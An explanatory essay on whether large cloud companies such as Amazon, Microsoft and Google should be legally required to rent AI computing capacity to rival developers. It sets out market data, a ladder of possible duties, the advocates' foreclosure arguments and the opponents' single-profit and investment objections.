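# Should Large Platform Companies Have to Rent Their Computing Capacity to Rivals?

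## Who owns computing capacity and what opening it would mean

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) need a great deal of computing capacity, and many of them rent it. The largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, cloud companies known as hyperscalers, which also sell their own AI products. An AI start-up may therefore depend on a competitor for its most important input. Some scholars and campaigners want the law to make these companies serve rivals on fair terms, as it has done with railways and telephone lines. Others think such a duty would do more harm than good, or that it would address the wrong problem.

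### Compute, accelerators and cloud rental

"Compute" means the processing capacity of chips in data centres, which owners use themselves or sell by the hour. The general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer works through most tasks in sequence. AI models need enormous numbers of simple calculations that can run at the same time, and chips built for this are called accelerators. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, describes graphics processing units (GPUs) as by far the most used kind. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video-game images. Google has its own accelerator design, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium.

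A developer needs accelerators both to train a model and to run it for users. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers little by little as the model works through a vast body of data, and for a large model this can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the model is called inference. Each answer takes some computation, so the total grows with the number of customers. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between running models and the research and training behind them. A developer short of compute may have no model to sell, or a good model that it can't offer to many people.

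Under cloud rental, the cloud company supplies the building, electricity and chips, and the customer uses the chips over a network. Small customers pay by the hour, while large ones sign multi-year contracts for a fixed quantity. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from hyperscalers and from neoclouds, which are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out accelerators.

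Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts them in "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's peak speed at a standard kind of low-precision arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on manufacturers' specifications, so performance on real work may differ.

### Shares of revenue and shares of chips

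Revenue is the usual measure of who controls the cloud. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives figures for the third quarter of 2026 from the market-research firm Synergy Research Group. Amazon took 26% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. A year earlier, the three had 29%, 20% and 13% (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). Their combined share fell by a point or two while the market grew 55%, to $168 billion in the quarter. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI early in 2026, entered the ranking with 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave had 2% each.

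Shares of cloud revenue are a poor guide to who owns the accelerators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company. Google's share of cloud revenue at about that time was 13%. Amazon led in cloud revenue by a wide margin but owned fewer accelerators than Google.

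Part of the gap arises because cloud revenue includes storage, databases, security software and a great deal of ordinary computing that doesn't use accelerators. Cloud revenue also excludes chips that owners keep for their own use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Meta had no cloud business and so doesn't appear among Synergy's leaders. A company can also earn cloud revenue on chips it doesn't own. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents that capacity out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

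Whether concentration appears to be rising or falling depends on the measure. The hyperscalers' combined share of cloud revenue fell a little in the year to autumn 2026. Ownership of accelerators, however, became more concentrated between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the share of the world's AI compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% to 71% over that period. The two series cover different companies and dates, so they don't contradict each other, but an advocate can pick whichever suits the argument.

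A developer can evidently be among the largest users of computing capacity without owning its chips, provided that someone will rent them to it. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of them rented. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory inside the largest owner, had about 1.6 million, though the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

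### Three pools of capacity

The effect of a duty to share computing capacity would depend on which accelerators it covers. Owners offer some to customers generally, reserve some for a partner under contract, and keep some for their own use.

Capacity on general offer, which any paying customer can rent, is smaller than the size of the cloud companies suggests. Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent Alphabet, said that about half or just over half of the company's machine-learning compute for the year would go to Google Cloud, according to a transcript published in March (Alphabet, 2026). Developers of rival models cannot rent all of that share, because it includes the chips on which Google runs its own Gemini models for business customers. Earlier buyers have already contracted for a good part of the rest. Google Cloud's backlog, meaning sales under contract but not yet delivered,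 was $462 billion at the end of March, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), and $514 billion a quarter later, according to Haranas's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (2026). The backlog also covers ordinary cloud services and some TPUs that Google will deliver to customers' own data centres, so it cannot be converted directly into a number of accelerators. The dispute over capacity on general offer is mostly about terms: price, waiting time, and how hard it is to switch providers.

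Another kind of capacity is already promised to a partner. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held around 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips at the end of 2025, and much of Anthropic's compute is there. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. To give a start-up a share of these chips, a regulator would have to override part of a contract and take capacity from Anthropic, whose models compete with those of Amazon, Google and xAI. The owners are therefore already renting this capacity to one rival, though it is closed to the others.

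Internal capacity is compute that a company keeps for its own products and research. Google uses it for DeepMind, search, advertising and video recommendations. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that DeepMind's work takes slightly under half of all Google's compute, including the Gemini models that run on the cloud side. A law opening internal capacity would require owners to rent out compute they have never offered to outsiders, and in a shortage, every chip that went to a rival would be taken from the owner's own work.

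Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in a podcast interview that the company allocates computing resources to DeepMind's frontier research first and then plans for its other businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He described the choice as "forgoing short-term revenues" and said that a new customer who wanted capacity for 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult" to get.

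Each company's managers set the boundaries between its pools and change them over time. Ashkenazi called the ability to shift capacity to where Google needs it "incredibly important". Colossus 1 was internal capacity until xAI rented it to Anthropic. A duty that applied to only one pool would therefore give owners a reason to reclassify their chips.

### A ladder of duties

Proposals to "open" compute range from modest to drastic. Suppose a start-up that already keeps its data with a hyperscaler asks it for 10,000 H100-class accelerators to train a model that would compete with the hyperscaler's own. That is only about 0.2% of what Google owned at the end of 2025, but it would be a large expense for the start-up. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 while its fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the average cost this implies, 10,000 would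 cost roughly $150 million to $200 million a year. The hyperscaler replies that it has no free capacity. The law might then require the following, from the weakest duty to the strongest.

1. *Let customers leave.* The hyperscaler must hand over the start-up's data promptly and without a fee, and must use technical standards that let its software run elsewhere. The start-up gets no accelerators from this. It gets a cheaper way to go to CoreWeave or Oracle and ask there, which helps if they have chips to rent and hardly at all if they don't.

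2. *Treat outside customers like one's own units.* This is a non-discrimination duty. If the hyperscaler's own AI team waits two months for new chips and pays a certain internal price, the start-up waits two months and pays the same. Much hangs on how far the comparison reaches. Read broadly, the duty would forbid the first call that Pichai described. On a narrow reading it would cover only the services that the cloud business sells, and DeepMind's priority would survive.

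3. *Supply any rival that asks.* The hyperscaler may no longer answer that it prefers other customers. The start-up gets its 10,000 accelerators on reasonable terms, or at least a fair place in the queue. When the capacity on general offer has run out, somebody must decide whether the start-up waits or an existing customer gives way.

4. *Open internal capacity.* Now the hyperscaler can't plead that its cloud has nothing left, because the chips in its own laboratory count too. The start-up could get its accelerators even in a shortage. One such request would cost DeepMind well under 1% of its estimated compute at the end of 2025. A hundred of them would take nearly two-thirds.

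5. *Separate the cloud business.* Under structural separation the owner of the infrastructure may not also own businesses that compete with its customers. The start-up would then deal with a landlord that has no model of its own to protect.

The duties are ordered by how much they interfere with the owner's business, which does not match how much computing capacity the start-up would receive. Separation is the most drastic measure, but it doesn't guarantee the start-up any chips. An independent cloud company might still sell all its capacity to Anthropic, or to its former parent, if they paid more. A duty to supply forbids the owner from refusing but leaves it with a motive to refuse, which separation would remove. Lawmakers who chose separation would also have to decide which of Google's accelerators went with the cloud business and which stayed with DeepMind.

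Proposals usually combine several of these duties. Asad Ramzanali's essay *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), calls on the United States Congress to require free data transfers and common standards, to adopt neutrality rules that require equal treatment and service to all customers on reasonable terms, and to make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses. It does not propose opening the laboratories' internal capacity.

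### The legal vocabulary

Competition law in most places restricts what a powerful company may do but doesn't forbid it to be large. The first test in European law is dominance, which means market power great enough for a company to act largely independently of competitors and customers. The corresponding test in American law is monopoly power. No company earns as much as a third of cloud revenue, so a case against a hyperscaler would probably need to be based on a narrower market, such as very large clusters of accelerators, or customers who can no longer switch.

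If a hyperscaler refuses to rent capacity to a start-up, lawyers call that a refusal to deal (in Europe, a refusal to supply). If it agrees but gives its own AI team faster delivery or a better price, that is self-preferencing. Either may lead to foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of a market, or weakening them there, by denying or worsening an input they need. Conduct that fits any of these terms may or may not be illegal. Google's priority for DeepMind is self-preferencing in the plain sense, but a court might find it lawful. American and European courts apply different tests.

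The law can also either punish abuse after it happens or set rules beforehand. To punish abuse, an authority or an injured rival has to bring a case and prove market power and harm on the facts. Rules set beforehand bind certain companies whether or not anyone has shown harm in the particular instance, as the European Union's Digital Markets Act binds the firms it designates as gatekeepers. Cases fit the facts better, but they are slow, and this market moves quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, so a start-up that won its 10,000 accelerators after three years in court might find that they were no longer enough to compete. Rules are faster to apply, but they risk forbidding conduct that hurts nobody.

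There are three main positions in the debate. Supporters of a duty to serve argue that compute has become something like a utility, and that owners who compete with their customers can't be trusted to share it fairly unless the law makes them. Opponents argue that companies will build less capacity if they must share it, and that owners already put spare chips to other uses or rent them out as interruptible capacity, which they can take back at short notice. A third group would let owners choose their customers but regulate the contracts, especially the fees and technical obstacles that keep customers from moving to another cloud.

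## The case for making owners serve their rivals

The case for a duty to serve starts from a conflict of interest. A hyperscaler earns money by renting chips to an AI start-up, but loses money if the start-up's product draws customers away from the hyperscaler's own. It also decides how many chips the start-up gets, when, and at what price.

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, make the fullest scholarly argument for a remedy in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their "antimonopoly" approach includes lawsuits against abuse, but it would also revive the kind of rules that American lawmakers wrote for railways and telephone companies, and add public investment and publicly owned alternatives. They grant that AI products change quickly, but say that the supply chain underneath is fairly stable, and that the ways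 an owner can abuse it are familiar enough for the law to forbid them in advance. If the government waits, they argue, owners will have time to entrench themselves in politics as well as in the market.

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) turned such ideas into a draft bill for the United States Congress. Asad Ramzanali works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Sitaraman's university. His essay for *Issues in Science and Technology* focuses on innovation, arguing that if three companies can choose which AI applications succeed based on their own interests, some uses of the technology may fail before they become popular.

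### How an owner can hold a rival back

Economists distinguish input foreclosure, which restricts a rival's access to something it needs, from customer foreclosure, which cuts it off from buyers. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* uses both ideas to analyse how the owners of chips, clouds and operating systems might come to dominate AI services. Compute is an input, and its owner can use it against a rival in several ways.

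The owner's bluntest option is to refuse. The start-up that wanted 10,000 accelerators then has to find them elsewhere or give up its model. A refusal is easy to notice and complain about, but the owner can get much the same result by quoting a price the start-up can't pay. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore think a duty to serve also needs a rule on prices.

Delay is harder to prove, because in a shortage somebody has to wait anyway. A start-up that gets its chips six months after the owner's laboratory will train its model six months later. Ramzanali cites a Federal Trade Commission report in which one hyperscaler put a start-up behind a large AI partner when chips were scarce.

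The owner can also deliver on time but supply something worse, such as older chips or slower connections between them. If the rival buys finished AI answers instead of chips, the owner can deliver them more slowly, let more requests fail, or keep the best features for its own products. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, expect foreclosure in AI to mostly take this form, because outsiders can't see who gets priority inside a data centre and the owner can always blame capacity or safety. They draw on economic work suggesting that an owner may do best by keeping its rivals "living but not thriving", since customers like a platform with many products.

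A cloud company is also well placed to notice which of its customers are growing fast. Narechania and Sitaraman report complaints from several software firms that Amazon copied products that ran on its cloud and sold its own versions. Even when the owner gives these firms full access to its cloud, investors may stop funding any business that the platform could easily copy, an area venture capitalists call the "kill zone".

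### When refusal pays

An owner profits from refusing to serve a rival only if enough of the rival's customers switch to the owner's own product. Suppose the hyperscaler earns $20 million a year in profit from renting to the start-up, and would earn $100 million a year in profit from the start-up's customers if they all switched to its own AI product. By refusing, it gives up the $20 million and gains $1 million for every 1% of those customers who switch, so refusal pays only if more than 20% do. If 40% switch, the hyperscaler is $20 million a year better off, and if 10% switch, it is $10 million a year worse off.

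The other customers may choose a different AI company, stop buying, or stay with the start-up because it has found chips elsewhere. Whether refusing is profitable therefore depends heavily on other suppliers. Suppose 40% of customers would switch to the hyperscaler if the start-up closed, but the start-up has a three-in-four chance of renting equivalent chips from CoreWeave and keeping all its customers. The hyperscaler can then expect only 10% to switch, which is below the 20% it needs to break even, so it loses $10 million on average by refusing.

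A shortage, by contrast, makes refusal more attractive for two reasons. The start-up is less likely to find chips elsewhere, and the hyperscaler can rent the withheld chips to another waiting customer, unless it needs them to serve the customers it has won. If the other customer yields a profit of $15 million, refusal costs the hyperscaler only $5 million and the break-even point falls to 5%. In a market as tight as the one Google describes for 2027, an owner loses little by turning a rival away, so the advocates' worry is more plausible than it would be if chips were idle.

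Giving a rival worse service may be profitable even where refusing to serve it isn't. Suppose slower chips drive 5% of the start-up's customers to the hyperscaler, but the hyperscaler has to take $2 million off the start-up's bill. It gains $5 million from the new customers, which leaves it $3 million better off, and it keeps its tenant. If it had refused outright and won 15% of the customers, it would have lost $5 million overall. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, after work by Steven Salop and David Scheffman in the 1980s.

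A well-known objection is that an owner with real power over chips could simply charge more for them instead of shutting rivals out. If a start-up can make $100 million from its customers and the hyperscaler could make only $60 million from the same people, the hyperscaler does better to let the start-up carry on and take, say, $80 million in rent. On this view, a monopolist has only one profit to collect and gains nothing by destroying a more capable tenant. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the theory has exceptions and that AI may be one of them. It fails, for instance, when a contract stops the owner from raising the rent, or when the tenant threatens to displace the owner's main business in a few years. A hyperscaler might well give up rent now to protect its search engine or office software.

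### A formal model of worse service

In *The Inference Bottleneck*, a companion to the essay of the same title, Gaston Besanson (2026) of the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires works out mathematically when an owner would treat its rivals worse. The paper models the sale of inference, not the rental of chips. One company sells access to an AI model and runs its own app on it. Identical rivals pay for the same access and sell competing apps.

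Besanson writes the quality of an app as $Q = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)e$. Here $q$ is the service that the owner supplies (its speed, reliability and features), $e$ is the developer's own effort, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the owner's service in the result. Consumers choose by quality and price, according to a standard formula in which a better app wins a larger share without taking the whole market. Better service costs the owner more to provide, but it also attracts more paying rivals. Under these assumptions the owner serves its own app better than its rivals' apps when

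$$\alpha\, m\, s_U\,[(1-s_U)+s] \;>\; \frac{p\,\rho\,\eta}{q}.$$

The left side measures what the owner gains when consumers respond to a difference in service, where $m$ is the profit margin on the owner's app, $s_U$ is that app's market share and $s$ is the share of each rival. The right side measures the fees that the owner loses when it drives rivals off. There, $p$ is the fee that a rival pays for access, $\rho$ is the probability that a rival signs up, $\eta$ measures how strongly that probability responds to better service, and $q$ is the service that rivals get. This is the same trade-off as the one between the start-up's customers and its $20 million. When rivals can move to another supplier more easily, $\eta$ is higher and the owner gains less by treating them badly.

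Besanson proves this condition from his assumptions. He also shows that, if market shares and the rivals' service stay fixed, the gap in service widens as $\alpha$ and $m$ rise and narrows as $p$ and $\eta$ rise. The effect of adding more rivals is ambiguous. In a two-period extension, the owner serves everyone equally well until rivals have built their products around its model, then lets the rivals' service worsen until they are only just willing to stay.

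However, a gap in service can arise without sabotage. The term with $(1-s_U)$ comes from the owner improving its own app, and only the term with $s$ comes from holding rivals back. With 20 equal rivals, the first term is at least 20 times as large as the second. Under these equations, an owner with an app still has some reason to serve rivals worse than a seller without an app would, which supports the case for separation.

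The figures for real companies have a much weaker basis. Besanson calls them a "comparative risk mapping", and he chose several of the inputs by judgement. On a scale of service from 0 to 1, he puts the gap at 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Google's figure doesn't follow from his formula. He gives Google $\alpha = 0.8$, $m = 0.4$ and 20 rivals, and sets $p$ at 0.15 and $\rho$ and $\eta$ at 0.5. Whatever Google's market share, the left side of the condition is then at most 0.084 and the right side at least 0.0375. With his cost parameter at 1, the gap is the difference between the two sides, so it can't exceed 0.05. His estimate that discrimination costs society $35 billion to $95 billion a year deserves little weight, because it depends on these gaps and on an assumed harm of roughly $8 to $25 per user.

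Measuring the service that rivals receive could settle more than calibration can. Besanson and Celani propose sending identical requests through the owner's app and through the access it sells to rivals. An auditor would flag a difference of more than about 15% in the slowest response times or in the rate of refused requests if it lasted over a rolling seven-day window and the owner had no documented reason for it. As of April 2026, Besanson had found no systematic public measurements of this kind.

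### Railways, power lines and data centres

Advocates also have to explain why competition won't solve the problem by itself, and they do so by comparing computing to public utilities. The comparison dates back to at least 1961, when the computer scientist John McCarthy predicted that computing might "someday be organized as a public utility", like the telephone system. In *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (2025), the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly, wants governments to treat the cloud as infrastructure akin to electricity or telecommunications.

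The economic basis for the comparison is natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more could. A second railway line between the same two towns may cost as much as the first and leave each with half the traffic, so competition wastes money or doesn't last. Narechania and Sitaraman see similar forces in the cloud. Building data centres takes enormous capital. Leaving a provider is so troublesome that some businesses say a 20% discount elsewhere wouldn't be enough to make them switch. A cloud with many users also attracts more developers who know how to work with it, which attracts more users.

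The railway comparison is strongest on conflicts of interest. A railway that owned a coal mine had a reason to carry its own coal first. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required American railways to charge reasonable rates and forbade them to discriminate between shippers. The Hepburn Act of 1906 also barred them, with one exception, from carrying goods in which they had a stake. A hyperscaler that sells AI products likewise has a reason to serve its own business first. The argument is not much weaker if a second railway runs nearby, as long as rival mines can't easily reach it.

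The comparison with electricity fits less well. Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) points out that EU law separates infrastructure from services in energy and telecommunications and guarantees outsiders access on equal terms, but has no such rule for the cloud. In electricity, though, the rule applies to the wires. The owner of a power station doesn't have to sell its output to a competing generator, because power stations can compete with one another. A building full of accelerators is more like a power station, since several companies are building them at once, SpaceX has gone from using its own chips to renting them out, and a start-up can train a model in a data centre hundreds of miles away. Computing capacity is also less uniform than electricity, which is the same whoever generates it. A TPU and a GPU need different software, and Narechania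 and Sitaraman themselves observe that cloud companies are moving away from a uniform product. Nor can a busy accelerator take on another user the way a half-empty railway line can take another train.

It is therefore hard to argue that accelerator rental in general is a natural monopoly in the strict sense. Narechania argued in an earlier article that machine learning has the character of a natural monopoly, but that claim concerns the technology behind AI products and doesn't show that one company can run all the data centres at the lowest cost. Ramzanali relies on concentration instead. He puts the three hyperscalers' market share at 66%, close to that of the top three American broadband providers (68%) and airlines (63%), and well above that of the top three banks (35%). American airlines, though, have set their own fares since deregulation in 1978, so similar concentration hasn't always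 led to utility-style rules.

Advocates fairly reply that their case doesn't require a strict monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman say that lawmakers have long applied utility rules to oligopolies as well, and Besanson and Celani ask only whether switching would cost the customer a lot of money or greatly reduce quality. A company with ten years of data and software in one cloud faces something like a single supplier, however many others exist. So does a developer that needs a cluster so large that only two or three companies could provide it. A new start-up that wants 10,000 ordinary accelerators is less dependent on any one supplier. The utility analogy is a good argument for equal treatment and separation, which address the owner's divided interests, but a weaker one for requiring owners to supply anyone who asks.

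### What the advocates ask for

Narechania and Sitaraman would start at the top of the ladder, with separation, because it is easier to check. An inspector can easily see whether a cloud company owns an AI laboratory. To find out whether the company favours that laboratory, the inspector must watch prices and queues, or wait for complaints from customers who are afraid of their supplier. Because a separated cloud company could still favour some customers, they would add duties of equal treatment and open access. They concede that a company which runs chips, cloud and models together may serve its customers better than separate companies could. They compare the question with an unresolved dispute over whether cable companies should open their lines to competing internet providers, and say it is hard to tell the owners' technical arguments from their commercial interests.

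Ramzanali's draft bill would give cloud companies twelve months to stop owning businesses that develop or sell AI models, AI applications or finished software. The cloud companies could still use AI to improve their own operations. Ramzanali thinks shareholders might even gain from the separation, since some customers avoid buying from a competitor. Cloud companies could not discriminate between similar customers in access, price or quality, or favour businesses they have invested in when supply is short. They could use customers' private data only to provide their cloud services. Injured companies could sue for three times their losses. The bill would also ban volume discounts and free cloud credits, which Ramzanali regards as tools for locking customers in, although many start-ups begin on such credits.

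His essay calls for a duty to serve everyone, but the draft bill only forbids a cloud company from refusing one customer what it gives a similar one. A company that turned away every new customer because all its chips were under contract would apparently comply. The start-up would be entitled to equal treatment in the queue, but it might still not get 10,000 accelerators.

The Open Markets Institute comes closer to a true duty to supply. It wants a dedicated regulator to keep the cloud open to everyone on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and the big three to sell their cloud businesses. In the Financial Times article *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three*, it describes separation as the most ambitious step and says regulators could mandate fair access with established tools. In *Taming the Hyperscalers*, it would accept functional separation for Europe, meaning that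 the parent company keeps the cloud business but has to run it at arm's length. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, also supports separation, non-discrimination and easier movement between clouds, according to Ramzanali's survey of the proposals.

Besanson and Celani ask for much less. Their "Neutral Inference" would apply only to providers that many products depend on. It would require equal service for similar buyers, fair access terms, and records of how an AI assistant chooses between its owner's tools and other people's. Besanson treats separating the businesses as a last resort because it would lose the savings from running them together. He would also tolerate a small gap in service because he thinks strict neutrality might discourage investment.

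| Proposal | Easier switching | Equal treatment | Supply to all comers | Internal capacity | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not proposed | First choice |
| Ramzanali, draft bill | Yes | Yes | Only if similar customers get it | Excluded | Within 12 months |
| Open Markets Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not proposed | Yes |
| Besanson and Celani | Not proposed | Yes, for inference | Fair terms for similar buyers | Not proposed | Last resort (Besanson) |

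None of the proposals in the table would let a rival demand the chips that an owner keeps for its own work. Ramzanali explicitly rules this out. He reasons that companies of every size run some of their own computers, so a law covering them all would be hard to administer. He accepts that a company like Meta, which builds data centres for its own AI, would therefore stay as integrated as before.

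The draft bill forbids a cloud company to favour its own units when it allocates a limited supply of the services it sells, but the wording leaves open whether that covers the priority Google gives DeepMind. The bill would not apply to an owner that stopped selling cloud services altogether.

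## The case against compulsory access

Opponents of a duty to serve deny that AI start-ups are trapped, doubt that owners gain by shutting them out, and expect companies to build fewer data centres if the law makes them share. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, has made these arguments to regulators in America and Europe. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar but shorter case in *How To Promote Greater Competition for Cloud Computing* (2025). He opposes neutrality mandates and limits on selling cloud and other services together, because he thinks customers benefit from the combination. To help new cloud companies, he proposes connecting data centres to the electricity grid faster.

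Some of this work has sponsors with a stake in the outcome. Amazon's cloud business commissioned Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025) and chose the question, though the consultancy says the findings are its own. According to the website InfluenceWatch, ICLE takes money from individuals, foundations and businesses but does not disclose its donors. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that also defends the present market, lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic among its larger donors in *Our Supporters*. Anthropic rents computing capacity from several of the others.

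### New suppliers and falling costs

If a start-up can rent equivalent chips elsewhere or buy its own, nobody needs to order a hyperscaler to serve it. ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* (2026), which opposes the European Union's plan to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers, points to a changing market. Amazon's share of cloud revenue fell from about 32% in 2021 to 28% in early 2026. Neoclouds earned about $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about 5% of a $129 billion market, and five of them ranked among the thirty largest providers.

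Copenhagen Economics counted over 100 companies offering compute for generative AI, several of which were more than doubling their revenue each year. Rental prices for popular GPUs fell from peaks of $8 an hour in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024. In a survey by Google Cloud, 93% of AI developers and users used either several clouds or a cloud and their own machines. The consultancy expects demand to move towards inference, which smaller suppliers can handle more easily than training a large model. It cites a forecast that inference will make up over 80% of AI work in data centres by 2028, up from 40% in 2023.

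Earlier prices give the argument some support. In comments to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2023, ICLE cited research by David Byrne, Carol Corrado and Daniel Sichel showing that Amazon's quality-adjusted prices for ordinary computing fell by about 5% a year until the end of 2013. They fell by 10.5% a year over the next three years, after Microsoft became a serious competitor and began to post its prices online. But ICLE also conceded that Amazon's GPU prices had stayed flat since at least 2017 and Google's since at least 2019. Competition between clouds can do little to lower the price of chips that all of them are struggling to buy. Levine accepts that cloud prices have risen with demand, and Google's warning about capacity for 2027 suggests that the cheap rentals of 2024 are a poor guide to what a start-up will find now.

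The count of 100 suppliers is also limited evidence of competition, because Copenhagen Economics could not determine how many of them offer services that a given buyer would regard as substitutes. It mentions an estimate that the three largest providers, with about 75% of the public cloud, might account for nearly 96% of new AI projects in the public cloud. Ownership of accelerators also grew more concentrated up to the end of 2025, despite the entry of new suppliers.

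Opponents disagree with one another about how easily new companies can enter the cloud market. ITIF argues in *Comments to FTC on Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* (2023) that the cloud needs so much capital and scale that regulators should not expect, or seek, a widely dispersed market. That may well be right, but it makes it harder to imagine other companies growing into providers like Amazon. ICLE considers the best argument against its own view to be the British competition authority's finding that Amazon and Microsoft each have significant market power and are protected by high barriers to entry. It responds that the same investigation found strong competition for new customers.

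Falling costs might still let a small company do without a large platform's chips. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a reply to Narechania and Sitaraman, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that the best model in the world is enormously expensive to train, but that followers can train one just as good about six months later for a fraction of the cost. They add that natural monopolies tend to be temporary: railways lost theirs to lorries, and mobile phones became a substitute for fixed lines. Their essay covers AI models and expressly leaves out cloud computing, which they agree looks substantially more concentrated, so it bears only indirectly on compute. A developer content to follow needs fewer chips and can choose among more suppliers, but training a leading model takes a cluster that few companies can provide.

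### Taking the profit in the rent

One objection to compulsory access is that an owner can raise the rent instead of turning rivals away. Economists at the University of Chicago developed this "single-profit" argument in the 1950s to counter the theory of leverage, which holds that a monopolist can use its power in one market to earn a second monopoly profit in the next.

Suppose customers will pay $100 a month for an AI service that uses $40 worth of computing. The owner of the chips would spend another $20 running its own version, leaving a profit of $40 per customer. A start-up can run an equally good version for $10, so it can pay up to $90 per customer for the chips. At a rent of $89, the owner makes $49 per customer, which is $9 more than it would make by shutting the start-up out and serving the customers itself.

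Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, complains in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) that regulators have revived the leverage theory for AI without mentioning its limits. He says economists and American courts have generally found the theory plausible only in specific circumstances. Economists have identified several of these circumstances, and some could arise in compute.

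One is a limit on the rent. If a long contract or a regulator held it at $60, the owner would make $20 from each of the start-up's customers and $40 from each of its own, so it would want to drive the start-up out. This is a problem for advocates of price regulation, because a low compulsory price gives the owner a motive to exclude rivals that it may not otherwise have had. The owner could no longer refuse to rent, but it could deliver late or supply slower chips, and someone would have to watch for that.

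A tenant may also threaten the owner's main business. Barnett recounts that in the American case against Microsoft in the early 2000s, the government claimed Microsoft had kept Netscape's web browser from reaching customers because the browser might come to threaten Windows.

Michael Whinston showed in 1990 that a monopolist can profit from keeping customers from a rival if the rival then becomes too small to survive in other markets. A model developer has to spread the cost of training over all its customers, so losing the customers it could serve only through one large cloud might hurt it in every market.

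The last condition concerns the owner's ability to promise that it will limit the number of tenants. The first tenant will pay a high rent only if it expects few competitors. But once the first tenant has signed, the owner gains by renting to others as well. The first tenant foresees this and offers less. An exclusive contract solves the owner's problem by keeping the others out. The OECD thinks that exclusivity clauses in AI infrastructure may warrant intervention because they can cut rivals off from chips. Barnett replies that AI developers typically deal with several cloud companies at once, which makes it less likely that rivals will be cut off.

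The owner in the textbook single-profit argument is a monopolist, and no hyperscaler is one. If CoreWeave rents equivalent chips for $60, the hyperscaler can't charge $89, but it also can't get rid of the start-up by refusing to rent to it. The danger arises when other suppliers are full and the owner has a reason to refuse the start-up rather than charge it more. The argument is a good reason not to presume that owners will exclude their rivals, but it doesn't establish that they never will.

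### The cost to investment

The objection opponents press hardest is that compulsory access would discourage investment, and it would apply even if owners did exclude rivals. A company has to pay for a data centre before it knows what the capacity will be worth, and that risk is less attractive if rivals have a right to share in the successes.

Suppose a company is considering spending $10 billion on a data centre. After running costs and in today's money, the centre will bring in $16 billion over its life if demand is strong and $6 billion if demand is weak. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is $11 billion, and the company gains $1 billion on average by building.

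Now suppose that rivals may claim the capacity at a regulated price, set so that a full data centre earns $12 billion. The regulator might think a 20% profit generous when looking back at a success. But when demand is weak, nobody will claim capacity at that price, and the owner still gets only $6 billion. Its average earnings fall to $9 billion, which would mean an average loss of $1 billion, so it doesn't build and the start-up has no capacity to rent.

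The damage comes from the price. If building costs $K$, the good outcome has probability $q$ and the bad outcome brings in $B$, the company breaks even only if the cap on the good outcome, $C$, satisfies

$$C \ge \frac{K-(1-q)B}{q}.$$

In the example, the cap must be at least $14 billion. With a cap of $15 billion, the company gains $500 million on average and goes ahead. Riskier projects need much higher caps. A $10 billion project with a one-in-four chance of returning $28 billion, and a return of $5 billion otherwise, is worth building on average but needs a cap of at least $25 billion. A regulator would have to defend a price two and a half times what the project cost to start-ups that can see only the project that succeeded.

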